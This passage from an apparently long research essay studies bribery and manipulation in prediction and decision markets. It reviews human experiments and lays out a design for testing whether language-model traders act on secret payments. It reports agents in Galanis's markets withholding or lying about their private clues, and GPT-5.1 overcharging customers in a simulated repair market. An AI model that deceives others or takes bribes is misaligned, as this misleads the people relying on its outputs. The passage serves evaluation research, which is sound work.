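This time the manipulators reduced accuracy. They also made the market less liquid, meaning it became harder to trade without moving the price. Some ordinary traders tried to profit by trading against the manipulators, but not enough to undo the harm. Liquidity also fell when manipulation was merely possible.

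The manipulator started with the same cash and shares as everyone else, about a twelfth of the total, so a manipulator does not need exceptional wealth to do damage. As in the experiment by Deck and colleagues, there was a single manipulator whose pay did not depend on trading profit, and the other traders could only suspect that one was present. This experiment also based the manipulator's reward on the last price alone, which a manipulator can move with a burst of buying in the final seconds. The design is probably the closest human counterpart to a secret bribe paid on the closing price.

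### Decisions under suspicion

*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) gave the people watching the market a real choice, which none of these earlier experiments had done. In each of 14 sessions at the University of Exeter, eight students traded and four acted as managers. There were three possible states, X, Y and Z, and the traders bought and sold a security for each. Only the security for the true state paid out. As in Plott and Sunder's design, if the true state was X, half the traders learned that it was not Y and the other half learned that it was not Z. The managers saw every transaction price and then voted for the status quo or for one of three policies, each suited to a different state.

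Managers received 400 units if the chosen policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it did not, and received 100 under the status quo. A manager should therefore vote for a policy only if its chance of being right is above 62.5%. In some periods, two of the eight traders received 1,000 units if the managers adopted the policy for the state that these two knew to be false, and lost 400 if the managers chose the correct policy. In half the sessions, everyone knew at the start of each period whether the two had this incentive. In the rest, the other participants knew only that there was a 50% chance that they did.

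Suppose Y is true, and the two paid traders are among the four who know that X is false. Without manipulation, all eight traders think Y is possible, while only four think X is and four think Z is. Y therefore attracts the most buyers, and traders can infer from its price that it is true. If the paid traders bid for X and avoid Y and Z, X and Y each have six willing buyers. Nobody can break the tie, because the four traders who know only that Z is false can't tell X from Y. Choo and colleagues predicted that the paid traders could hide the true state but could not make the false one look more likely.

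That is roughly what happened. Prices in the table are average closing prices, and payoffs are in experimental units.

| | Nobody paid, and all know it | Nobody paid, but others suspect it | Two traders paid, and all know it | Two traders paid, but others only suspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state has the highest price | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| Managers adopt the right policy | 93% | 76% | 59% | 43% |
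| Managers adopt the policy that manipulators would want | 2% | 5% | 21% | 20% |
| Managers keep the status quo | 2% | 14% | 14% | 34% |
| Payoff from trusting the prices | 343 | 374 | 180–230 | 130–175 |
| Payoff implied by the managers' votes | 312 | 237 | 78 | 78 |

The ranges in the fifth row depend on how clear a lead the managers would require before following the highest price.

Suspicion alone led managers to make worse decisions. When nobody was paid but the managers could not be sure of it, prices were as informative as ever, and a manager who always followed them would have earned 374 units. The managers' actual votes were worth 237. They chose the status quo more often and adopted the right policy in 76% of markets instead of 93%. The share of individual votes for the right policy fell by 16 percentage points. This drop narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance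 (p = 0.065), but the rise in votes for the status quo met it.

Prices were less accurate when some traders were secretly paid, but they were still informative. Managers again failed to use that information and ended up with less than the 100 units they could have had by ignoring the market. Caution cannot explain this, because a cautious manager votes for the status quo. Many managers instead voted for a policy that prices had marked as less likely, even though a clear lead in price was usually reliable. When the highest price was at least four times the next, it pointed to the true state in 25 of 28 markets with paid traders. Distrust was justified in five of the 14 sessions, however, where managers would have done better in markets with paid traders by choosing the status quo than by following prices.

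The paid traders profited from manipulation. They averaged 605 units when everyone knew about them and 667 when the others did not, compared with 250 if they had done nothing and the managers had then chosen correctly. Given the policies adopted, these averages imply that the manipulators lost only about 16 and 28 units in the market, respectively, out of a starting endowment worth 250. They also didn't need to fool anyone completely, because creating enough doubt for the managers to keep the status quo earned them 100 units instead of a loss of 400. Similarly, a briber who only wants to stop a good decision just needs to create enough doubt about it.

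### Trading alone and trading against a rival

Choo and colleagues' securities paid out regardless of what the managers decided, so their market had no cancelled trades, which can let a trader push a price for free. Teschner and colleagues studied cancelled trades directly, using an LMSR and participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant saw two urns of 100 balls, each holding either 32 or 68 black balls, and traded in one market per urn on the chance of drawing a black ball. The program told participants how many black balls each urn held, so ignorance could not explain false prices.

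In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone under one of four decision rules. Under the deterministic rule, the program picked the urn with the higher price, and under the probabilistic rule, it was only more likely to pick that urn. In the two comparison groups, prices could not affect the choice because either both markets settled or the urn was picked at random. In about half the cases, a trader could profit by getting the worse urn chosen. In those cases, the errors in the two prices added up to about 33 points when both markets settled, and nearly 6 points more under either of the rules that used prices. In the other cases, the rule made no clear difference.

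The effect on decisions was small. Choosing the higher price would have picked the worse urn 22% of the time under the deterministic rule, compared with 17% to 19% in the comparison groups. Even fully informed people with no reason to mislead therefore set the prices in the wrong order about one time in six. Under the probabilistic rule, the random element raised the share of wrong choices to 40%. (The experiment tried only one version of that rule.)

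People earned much less than they could have, since manipulation would have paid five times as much as honest trading on average. This was after Teschner and colleagues had screened out nearly half of the applicants for failing a test on the rules. They say that most traders have a deeply ingrained habit of pushing a price towards what they believe, and that they felt it themselves when trying out the experiment.

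In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, and the difference disappeared. The total error was 0.6 points lower under the deterministic rule than under the random one. Teschner and colleagues take this to mean that a second trader eliminates manipulation, but the data don't support so strong a claim. The estimate has a standard error of 5 points, so it is also compatible with an increase of 6 points, as large as in the first experiment. The experiment is weaker evidence that a second trader eliminates manipulation than that a second trader makes it harder.

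It also does not test bribery. Teschner and colleagues mention separate 2013 experiments by Henner Gimpel and Florian Teschner in which participants in conditional decision markets did have an outside interest in the decision. They list these experiments among the studies that found manipulation.

### Small shocks in 817 live markets

Laboratory markets last a few minutes, but Rasooly and Rozzi followed real ones for up to two months in the Manifold experiment described earlier. Their registered plan, *Experimental evidence on price manipulability* (2023), was for 849 markets. They dropped 32 after finding that these broke the entry rules, which did not change the main results. They bet at most once in each market, and the other traders did not know that an experiment was under way.

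The group of markets they had pushed up began ten points above the group they had pushed down. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Traders had undone a quarter of the change in the first week and 44% in two months.

Markets where somebody had traded in the 24 hours before the bet recovered best. They reversed about half of the bet's effect in a week, while the others reversed about a fifth. Markets on questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus reversed 47%, compared with 23% for the rest, but only 9% of the markets were of this kind and the difference could be due to chance. Markets with at least the median number of traders reversed 33%, and smaller ones 17%. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which had 56 on average, nearly two-thirds of the effect remained after a week. Busy markets may differ from quiet ones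 in other ways, so these comparisons do not prove that extra traders cause a faster recovery.

A false price can last even if nobody believes it. In one of Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, 11 traders held fixed opinions, spread evenly between 0 and 100%, that did not change with the price. After an outsider pushed the price from 50% to 55%, only about 40% of the change ever disappeared. Each trader bet a little more against the higher price but stopped before the risk became uncomfortable, and their combined bets were too small to bring it back to 50%. More of the change disappeared when there were more traders or when they initially agreed with one another.

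An earlier field experiment had a very different result. In the 1990s, Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racegoers, who see similar races again and again, may largely agree on what the odds should be, which could explain the difference. Studies of historical attempts to manipulate election markets also found that prices usually returned close to their old level but, unlike a randomised experiment, could not show what prices would have been without the attempts.

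Rasooly and Rozzi included only Manifold markets in which a five-point price change would cost no more than 200 units of the site's currency, then worth $2 in charitable donations. In a follow-up, they moved prices by four points in 110 markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices in the two groups still differed on each of the six days with full data. Among markets with a trade in the previous 24 hours, traders reversed 43% of the change, compared with 51% in the markets that used the charity currency, so there is no sign that real money helped these markets recover.

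### What to expect from other payments

None of these experiments varied only the size of the payment, so they don't show how large a bribe must be to work. The payments that worked were far larger than the cost of earning them. In Choo and colleagues' markets, the manipulators gained over 350 units compared with doing nothing and lost fewer than 30 in trading. The formula predicts that traders would switch to manipulating for a much smaller payment. But many of Teschner and colleagues' lone traders passed up manipulation that was profitable even without a bribe, which suggests that people would need larger payments than the formula implies and would vary more in their response. A payment that barely covers the expected loss will probably persuade few people to manipulate.

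The share of wealth a manipulator needs depends on which price is used. A twelfth was enough to distort a closing price, and a quarter, split between two traders, was enough to confuse voters. The manipulators in Deck and colleagues' experiment had a third, but no version of the experiment gave them less, so we don't know whether a smaller share would have been enough. Distorting an average price over the whole trading period should take more money than distorting a closing price. Adding honest traders should help, though evidence from Manifold suggests they may correct an error too slowly for a decision due within a week.

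Knowing about the manipulators helped the other traders only a little, raising the share of markets that ranked the true state first from 68% to 75%. Suspicion harmed the managers' decisions more than the prices. In markets that were under suspicion but had no secretly paid traders, always picking the policy with the highest price would have been right 95% of the time, while the managers were right 76% of the time. In markets with secretly paid traders, the same rule would have been right 68% of the time and the managers were right 43% of the time. A decision market with a fixed rule avoids the harm from the managers' distrust, but it also removes the option to fall back on the status quo, and paid traders who knew the rule might have traded differently.

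In all the laboratory experiments with side payments, the other participants at least knew that someone might have a reason to mislead them. Only the traders on Manifold had no such warning, and the bets there were small and made only once. The laboratory results may therefore understate the effect of a well-funded bribe in a market where nobody has considered bribery. They are more comparable to a market of language models that are warned about manipulators in their prompt, as Galanis's were.

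## Setting up the test and measuring the market with nobody paid

Unlike student participants, a language model doesn't remember earlier rounds of an experiment, so a tester can run the same market hundreds of times with the same clues and change only the information about money in one trader's prompt.

### Six versions of one market

Suppose a company must choose between advertising campaigns A and B. A campaign succeeds if it meets its sales target in at least two of three countries. Three traders each privately learn how both campaigns would do in a different country. Each campaign has its own LMSR market with b = 100. The company runs the campaign with the higher closing price, and the operator cancels all trades on the other. The tester uses only cases in which exactly one campaign would succeed, so the traders' combined clues always reveal the right choice.

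The tester runs this market in six versions, or arms.

| Arm | What one trader's prompt contains | What the other two traders know |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | Nothing about outside money | Nothing |
| Secret payment | An offer of a fixed sum if the company picks a named campaign | Nothing |
| Possible payment | The same offer, but only in half the markets | There is a 50% chance that someone has such an offer |
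| Disclosed payment | The same offer | Who has the offer, how much it is and which campaign it favours |
| Unrelated payment | The same sum whichever campaign the company picks | Nothing |
| Instructed adversary | An order to get the worse campaign chosen, with no money attached | Nothing |

Comparing the secret payment with no payment measures the bribe's total effect, including any effect of merely mentioning money or lengthening the prompt. The unrelated payment has those side effects too, so comparing it with the secret payment isolates the effect of the incentive. This control is worth including because wording alone can move these markets. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) made price bubbles larger or smaller by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged specific trading habits.

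The possible-payment arm allows two comparisons, as in the experiment by Choo and colleagues. When nobody has an offer, the market differs from the no-payment arm only in the warning, so any loss of accuracy is due to suspicion. When somebody has an offer, comparing the market with the secret-payment arm, which differs only in having no warning, shows whether the warning helps honest traders. A tester who borrows Galanis's prompt needs to delete its warning about manipulators from the other arms.

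Disclosure gives honest traders more information than a general warning does, because they learn whose trades to discount and in which direction. If accuracy recovers under disclosure but not under a general warning, honest traders can correct for a bribe when they know who took it, but can't identify that trader on their own.

The instructed adversary shows how much damage a trader in that position can do when it doesn't have to consider its own profit. If adversaries do damage and traders offered bribes do not, those traders either turned the money down or failed to see how to earn it. If neither does damage, the market may be robust, or the model may be bad at sabotage. A bribed trader might do more damage than the adversary, because it also wants to protect its market profit and so may trade less conspicuously and mislead the others more.

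A coin toss should decide which campaign the offer favours. If offers always favoured the worse campaign, any trader who guessed the pattern could infer the answer from the offer. The tester should also run the arms at the same time, with the same model versions. In Galanis's second wave of 1,728 markets, agents read a summary of the earlier findings before trading. This had no detectable effect on accuracy, but Galanis treats the comparison as weaker evidence than random assignment would give, because the waves ran one after the other.

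### Three measures of damage

Galanis measures price error by the logarithmic error, or log error:

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

Here p is the final price of Yes, and y is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. The error is the negative logarithm of the right answer's price. A price of 0.90 on the right answer gives an error of 0.11, a price of 0.50 gives 0.69, and a price of 0.10 gives 2.30.

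In an LMSR market, the traders' combined profit equals b times the fall in log error from the start of trading to the end. With b = 100, traders who move the price of the right answer from 0.50 to 0.90 earn £59 between them, and traders who move it from 0.50 to 0.10 lose £161.

Decision accuracy, here the share of markets in which the company picks the better campaign, counts every wrong choice equally, however costly.

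The third measure, loss from wrong decisions (often called regret), corrects for that. It is the value of the best option minus the value of the chosen one, averaged over all markets. Suppose success is worth £1,000. Picking an option with a 50% chance of success over one with a 60% chance loses £100 on average, while picking a 10% chance over a 90% chance loses £800. Two markets that each choose wrongly 20% of the time could therefore have average losses of £20 and £160.

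To calculate regret, the tester must know what the rejected option would have produced, which nobody learns in a live decision market. *CrashGym* (2026) avoids this problem by simulating a financial market that is about to crash. A language model recommends either forcing indebted investors to cut their positions or posting a standing offer to buy. The simulation is deterministic, so the experimenters can run it with each intervention and compare the results. They use regret to test whether a model chooses better after experimenting on a copy of the market. The same method would suit a test of bribery.

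### How many markets a test needs

A tester needs enough markets to tell a real fall in accuracy from bad luck. Suppose that unpaid markets choose correctly 90% of the time, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%. The usual test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference in either direction. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

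markets. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 markets per arm. A fall to 70% would need only about 60 per arm, but a fall to 85% would need about 680.

The whole experiment needs about 2,000 markets, more than six times 200, for two reasons. The possible-payment arm needs 200 markets with an offer and 200 without. Where a coin toss decides which campaign the offer favours, only about half of the markets have an offer for the worse campaign, so the tester must run 400 to get 200 of these. Making several comparisons also raises the chance of at least one false alarm. If the tester makes five comparisons and allows each a 1% false-alarm rate instead of 5%, the requirement rises from 200 to about 290.

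These figures are numbers of markets, not traders. Three traders in one market respond to the same prices and produce a single decision, so 200 markets give 200 observations of decision accuracy. Suppose accuracy is 90% without the bribe and 85% with it, with 200 markets in each arm. If the bribe had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about 13% of the time. Counting each trader as a separate observation would wrongly put that probability below 1%, and the tester could mistake chance variation for proof that the bribe worked.

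Even separate markets are not always independent. Begin and colleagues let each agent keep its winnings through a series of 50 questions, so an agent that did well early had more influence later. In a bribery test with this design, a paid trader's losses on the third question would reduce its influence on the fortieth. The whole series would then count as one observation, and Begin and colleagues' accuracy results come from only five such series. Giving every agent fresh money in each market avoids this dependence.

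The tester must also decide which models the conclusion is about. Two hundred markets with one model can show how that model behaves but not how language models behave in general, especially as copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. In Galanis's results, for example, one puzzle raised the average log error by 2.2 compared with the easiest. The standard error of this estimate was 0.57 if he treated every market as independent, which would make the difference almost certain. When he accounted for only 12 teams having played all the markets between them, the standard error rose to 2.6, and the difference could easily have been chance.

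### Galanis's four puzzles

Galanis ran over 4,000 markets on four puzzles about countries A, B and C, in which no trader had an outside payment. The easiest puzzle is the three-country example described earlier. The last column of the table shows what the price would be after each trader's turn if all three reasoned correctly.

| Puzzle | The answer is Yes if | What happened | Correct prices |
|---|---|---|---|
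| Easy | At least two countries pass | All three pass | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | All three pass | A and B pass, C fails | 0.25, 0.50, 0 |
| Hard | All three pass | All three pass | 0.25, 0.50, 1 |
| Very hard | Exactly two pass | All three pass | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

In the first three puzzles, each trader knows the result for one country. In the very hard puzzle, each trader knows two: trader 1 knows B and C, trader 2 knows A and C, and trader 3 knows A and B. Each sees two passes but doesn't know whether the remaining country also passed. Trader 1 therefore sets the price at 0.50, and trader 2 leaves it there.

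Trader 3 can now work out the answer because trader 2 did nothing. If C had failed, trader 2 would have seen one pass and one failure. It would also have known that B had passed, because trader 1 would have set the price to 0 if both B and C had failed. Trader 2 would therefore have known that exactly two countries had passed and raised the price to 1. Since it did not, C must have passed, so the answer is No and trader 3 sets the price to 0.

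A theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky implies that fully rational traders, given unlimited rounds of trading, would find the right answer to all four puzzles from any starting price. The theorem applies to separable contracts, which are roughly those where the market cannot get stuck at a price every trader accepts while the answer is still uncertain. If a market of language models fails on these puzzles, the cause is probably how the agents reason or trade.

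In January 2026, Galanis formed 12 teams of three traders from eight models. Eight teams consisted of three copies of one model, and the other four mixed models. The weakest model was gemma3:4b, a small model that Galanis ran locally, and the strongest was Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each team played 144 versions of the market, which combined the four puzzles with three lengths, three starting prices and two kinds of objective, with public comments either allowed or forbidden. This produced 1,728 markets, and a coding error added 44, so the first wave contained 1,772.

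In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with three newly released, more capable models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table lists the median final price of the right answer in January, the share of markets that finished within 0.1 of the truth, and the share that finished more than 0.9 away.

| Puzzle | Median price of the right answer, January | Close to the truth, January | Confidently wrong, January | Close to the truth, April | Confidently wrong, April |
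|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Almost 1 | 69% | 6% | 81% | 0% |
| Medium | Almost 1 | 69% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 44% | 26% | 51% | 19% |
| Very hard | 0.50 | 19% | 30% | 17% | 10% |

In January, the median market solved the medium puzzle almost perfectly, but one in seven markets ended up confidently wrong. If a tester had offered a bribe in one of those markets, the bribe would have appeared to cause the error.

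The April models solved the two easier puzzles much more reliably but made little progress on the very hard one, where two-thirds of their markets finished within 0.1 of 0.50. Galanis points out that such a price does traders no harm but is useless to anyone who wants a forecast. It also makes bribery cheap. If a decision depends on whether the price is above 0.50, a trader who believes the chance is exactly 50% can change the decision by raising the price one point, at an expected cost of 2p with b = 100.

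More capable models did not always avoid confident mistakes either. Galanis ranks teams by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding. In January, higher-scoring teams had a lower average error, mainly because they made fewer extreme mistakes. On the hard puzzle, however, 19% of the April markets were confidently wrong, compared with 16% for the four highest-scoring January teams.

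### Unpaid traders lose money

If every trader in Galanis's markets had reasoned correctly, each would have earned £25 on average. The January traders instead lost an average of £46. Traders in the first position lost about £58 and those in the second about £100, while those in the third gained about £20.

The bribe benchmark given earlier compares a false trade with a perfectly judged honest one. These agents often traded badly without a bribe, so the benchmark may misstate what a bribe costs them. A tester should instead compare a paid trader's market profit with that of unpaid traders in the same position, and offer the bribe to the trader in that position in every arm.

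The losses also cast doubt on the average log error of 5.18 that Galanis reports for January, when the median was 0.089. The markets started with an average error of 0.745. Combined profit equals b times the fall in log error, so the three traders' combined loss of £138 implies an average final error of about 2.1. Even if each trader had lost their full £1,000, the error could not have risen much above 31, but the highest recorded value is 34.5. Galanis gives this score when the right answer has a price of 0, to avoid an infinite error. The trading platform probably rounded some very low prices to 0. A tester can avoid this problem by calculating the error from the number of shares sold, and should report the median as well as the average.

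### Starting prices and messages

Galanis started markets at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70, partly to test whether manipulating the price would make them less accurate. The starting price had no detectable effect on the average error, but the experiment was too imprecise to rule one out. On the very hard puzzle, the worst markets had larger errors when they started closer to the truth, while the typical market was unaffected.

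A false starting price is a poor substitute for a bribed trader. The market maker that sets it has no private clue about the answer, so a sensible trader learns nothing from it. But when another trader moves the price, the move looks like evidence about that trader's private clue. A market could therefore recover easily from a false starting price and still end up with the wrong price when a bribed trader lies.

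Galanis also compared agents' public comments with their private notes, which only their later selves could read. The private notes averaged 84 words and the public comments 40, and the notes were longer on average in 99% of markets with comments. The difference in length is weak evidence of deception, because agents were prompted to write a justification in the notes and a comment in public. Galanis therefore had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each public comment revealed the agent's clue, withheld it or stated the opposite. Agents withheld their clues or lied about them more often on the harder puzzles. Reading the summary of earlier results also raised the odds of a more deceptive comment by a factor of about 2.4.

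Telling agents to maximise profit over all rounds, instead of only the current one, made no clear difference to how much they concealed. Anyone who uses concealment as a sign of bribery therefore needs to know how often unpaid agents also conceal things.

The timing of the comments suggests that many agents do not plan ahead. An agent with no trades left has nothing to lose by revealing its clue. In a nine-round market, traders 1 and 2 take their last turns in rounds 7 and 8, but they did not become clearly more open then. Comments became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market, even though trader 3 had another turn after round 6 of a nine-round market. If a bribe depends on the closing price, the tester should tell the agent which turn is its last. Otherwise, an agent that fails to earn the bribe may only have lost track of the rounds.

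### Markets that look more accurate

Other experiments make language models look like much better traders. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) adapted a design in which people often trade shares far above their value. Each agent starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. A share pays an average of 0.7 units per period, cash earns 5% interest, and after 30 periods the experimenters buy back every share for 14 units. The average payment on a share equals the interest on 14 units of cash, so a share is worth 14 throughout.

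With 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prices typically missed this value by about 0.7 units, and with 20 copies of GPT-3.5 by about 5. The average price in 19 human markets missed it by about 21. These are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. But every agent could calculate the value from the instructions, so the result shows that some models do the calculation and trade accordingly, not that they can learn from one another's trades.

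Even this market was not always steady. When Henning and colleagues put four copies of each of six models into one market, prices stayed near 14 in two runs and formed a bubble in the third. A tester who had used a bribe only in the third run might have blamed it for the bubble.

Ouyang and Sui ran a similar 20-period market with fourteen newer models. The agents relied heavily on recent returns when forecasting prices, and during bubbles they wrote about chasing rising prices. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found a similar pattern in another asset market, where bubbles usually formed when many agents expected past price movements to continue and few based their forecasts on what the asset was worth. Newer models are therefore not necessarily steadier, and an unpaid market can develop a large price error without anyone trying to cause one.

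Maresca's order-book markets had a known true probability, either 0.05 or 0.95. Each of the ten agents privately saw the results of 200 random draws with this probability, typically about ten successes if it was 0.05. Maresca ran 100 markets under each of four conditions. When the event was four days away and positions earned no interest, the final price missed the true probability by an average of two percentage points.

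The price was less accurate than a typical trader's own clue would have been. A trader who used only their own 200 draws would miss by about 1.3 points on average, and someone who could see all 2,000 draws would miss by about 0.4. The price came as close as it did because each clue was accurate. The average error also grew as trading went on. Part of the error may come from using the last trade as the price, since that trade can take place at either the buyers' or the sellers' best offer.

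Knowing the true probability is still a great advantage in a test of bribery. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a price of 0.05 was correct but gets a large log error. Measuring the price's distance from the true probability avoids this noise. Maresca also recorded each agent's stated probability, so a tester using this design could check whether a bribed trader knew the right price and traded against it.

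### Waiting for a better price

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, found that agents can also fail when they have no event to forecast. They repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, which gives each buyer and seller a private limit price. In their version, 11 buyers and 11 sellers could each trade one unit per round. The limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, so competition should have led to about six trades at around $2.

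Smith's human traders got close to the expected price of $2 within five rounds, when the typical deviation was 3.5%. For the language models, the fifth-round deviation was 28% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Only GPT-5.4 mini moved fairly steadily towards the expected price. Struski and colleagues ran each model ten times, and they warn that their experiment was not designed to compare larger models with smaller ones.

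The main cause was that agents were reluctant to accept another trader's offer. They usually improved on the best offer by one cent and waited for someone else to accept. GPT-5.4 often waited until the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers had closed, so many rounds ended before profitable trades could happen. It averaged 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round, and its markets captured only 36% to 67% of the possible gains.

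The first offer also influenced the other side of the market. With GPT-5.4, the first trader on the other side to respond almost always offered its own limit price, which left it no profit, whether a buyer or a seller had opened. A bribed trader might be able to exploit this by making an extreme opening offer, but Struski and colleagues did not test manipulation.

An LMSR market avoids this kind of standoff because an agent can always trade, but this also lets the agent buy far too much, as trader 1 did in the log described earlier. An order book limits such mistakes because each trade requires a willing trader on the other side.

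### Choosing the market for a bribery test

The results differ largely because the agents had to work out different things. In Henning and colleagues' markets, they could calculate the answer from the instructions, and in Maresca's, each agent had a good estimate from the start. On Galanis's harder puzzles, they had to infer what others knew from their trades, and in Struski and colleagues' markets, they had to agree on a price. The experiments also used different models, so the gaps between their results do not measure the effect of the task alone.

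This affects how much harm a bribe can do. Honest traders who know the right price can profit by correcting a false one, but those who have to learn from others' trades can be misled, as in the earlier three-country example. Prices in a market like Maresca's could therefore stay accurate despite a bribe that would make them badly wrong in one of Galanis's.

Galanis's medium puzzle had the best results when nobody was paid, with all 144 April markets close to the truth, but testing bribery on it would be misleading. Trader 3 knows that C has failed, and so knows the answer without looking at the price. In a three-round market, a bribe to trader 1 or 2 would seem harmless because trader 3 could correct the price afterwards. If trader 3 were bribed, nobody would have a turn left to correct it.

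The easy puzzle is a better choice. No trader knows the answer alone, so a lie can mislead the others. Strong models also usually solve it when nobody is paid. The average errors in Galanis imply that the April price finished on the right side of 0.50 in at least 141 of 144 markets (98%). Detecting a fall of ten percentage points from that level would take only about 100 markets per arm.

The two-campaign market described above uses the same rule as the easy puzzle but gives each trader two clues and two prices to follow, so its accuracy may be lower. A pilot of 100 markets with no paid traders would measure an accuracy near 90% to within about six percentage points. If accuracy were near 50%, the company would be doing no better than tossing a coin, and the tester would need an easier puzzle or a stronger model before offering anyone a bribe.

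## Whether a language model acts on a payment, and how the amount matters

The break-even formula describes a trader who wants money. A language model has no bank account and nothing to spend money on, so a payment is only text in its prompt. Its response may depend on both the amount and who appears to have written the text.

Suppose a trader in the two-campaign market stands to gain £20 if the company picks campaign B. There are at least three ways to tell the trader about the payment.

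- The rules of the market can include the money in its payoff: market profit, plus £20 if B wins.
- The operator, meaning the person or firm that deployed the agent, can give it a goal that covers the money, such as maximising income from all sources.
- Another party can send it a message during trading and promise £20 for B.

A trader who only wanted money would treat a payoff rule, a goal from the operator and a stranger's offer alike, but a language model may not. A payoff rule looks like an exercise to solve. The operator's goal is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. A stranger's offer resembles the bribes described in news reports and codes of conduct, and developers also train models to refuse to take part in wrongdoing. The same model might therefore collect the £20 under the rules but report a person who messages it to offer the same amount.

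The prompt can also unintentionally determine whether an agent accepts a bribe. Galanis told agents to maximise their expected payoff. If an outsider then offers £20, the agent has to decide whether "payoff" includes it. An agent that takes the word to mean market profit will turn the bribe down because of how it read the instructions, so its refusal is weak evidence of integrity. A tester should state whether outside money counts, or run the experiment both ways.

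### Plotting the response

A natural response curve plots the share of trials in which the agent moves the price past 0.60 against the payment divided by the break-even amount. Moving a price from 0.40 to 0.60 with b = 100 costs an expected £8.11, which is the break-even amount, so offers of £2, £4, £7, £9, £16, £41 and £162 range from about a quarter of break-even to 20 times it. Trials with no offer provide the baseline.

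A profit-maximising agent pushes the price at the baseline rate until the payment passes break-even, and then does so nearly 100% of the time. An agent that always refuses stays at the baseline rate whatever the payment. One that treats any offer as an instruction pushes the price even for £2, at an expected loss of £6. The rate could also rise and then fall, if being offered £162 for a push that costs £8 makes the agent suspicious. Fitting a single S-shaped curve would hide that fall, so the tester should also plot the raw shares.

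Changing b, unlike changing only the bribe, can show whether the agent is weighing gain against loss or just reacting to a large number. With b = 1,000, the same push costs £81, so a £20 bribe is two and a half times break-even in the first market and a quarter of break-even in the second. An agent that weighs gain against loss accepts only in the first market, while one that reacts to the £20 figure behaves the same way in both.

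The tester can do this inexpensively by freezing a market just before the agent's last turn and asking for its order 50 times at each of the seven amounts and at zero. This takes 400 calls to the model and measures each share to within about 14 percentage points. The result holds only for that moment in that market, so it is better to test several moments. The tester should calculate the break-even amount from the probability the agent states, since a mistaken agent may think the push costs it nothing.

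Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, drew curves of this kind for six models that are now old. Each model acted as a personal assistant and decided whether its user should accept money for waiting, walking, going hungry or receiving an electric shock. For a given inconvenience, they tried 100 amounts between €0.10 and €1,000, five times each, and estimated the amount at which the model accepted half the time.

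Most models had a sharp threshold for accepting a payment, but the amount varied widely between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted an hour's wait for €0.20, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for €11.09. GPT-4o accepted a shock at half the user's pain tolerance for about €149, while Mixtral refused even €1,000.

The money went to the user and taking it was not corrupt, so these amounts are not the prices of bribes. The irregularities are more useful for designing a bribery test. Every model, in at least one scenario, tended to reject or undervalue money offered for no inconvenience, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, the models often called the offer suspicious. A bribe for the free push in a decision market is also money for nothing, so a model might refuse it there and accept it where the push is costly, which is the reverse of what the formula predicts.

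Some models also refused exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting similar amounts. Llama 3.3 accepted €0.96 to wait an hour when the prompt was in English but refused €1,000 when it was in Chinese. A tester who offers only round sums, in one wording, could easily mistake such a quirk for a threshold.

### When the money is part of the game

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, had GPT-4o play games for points and told it what each point was worth. It played the same way at $0.50, $50 and $5,000 a point. This is limited evidence that money doesn't matter to the model, because raising the value of every point multiplies all the payoffs by the same number, and even a purely selfish player who is indifferent to risk would not change its play. A bribe, by contrast, makes only one choice more valuable.

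The same experiment has better evidence on that point. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner has already cooperated gets 45 points for cooperating and 90 for betraying the partner. In another version, the player gets 75 for cooperating and 80 for betraying. Human players in an earlier study cooperated 15% of the time in the first version and 50% in the second. GPT-4o cooperated 90% and 98% of the time, so it gave up 45 points almost as readily as 5.

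GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is now mainly of historical interest. On the same tasks, OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated. They did accept other players' offers in a bargaining game, but a selfish player would do that too. Whether payoffs matter can therefore differ even between models from the same company.

A more recent model cheated for money. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to simulate a market for expert services, such as car repair, where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer does not. Half the customers have a big problem and half a small one. A major treatment costs the seller 6 and fixes either problem. A minor treatment costs 2 and fixes only the small one. In the version without regulation, a seller can provide the minor treatment and charge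 for the major one.

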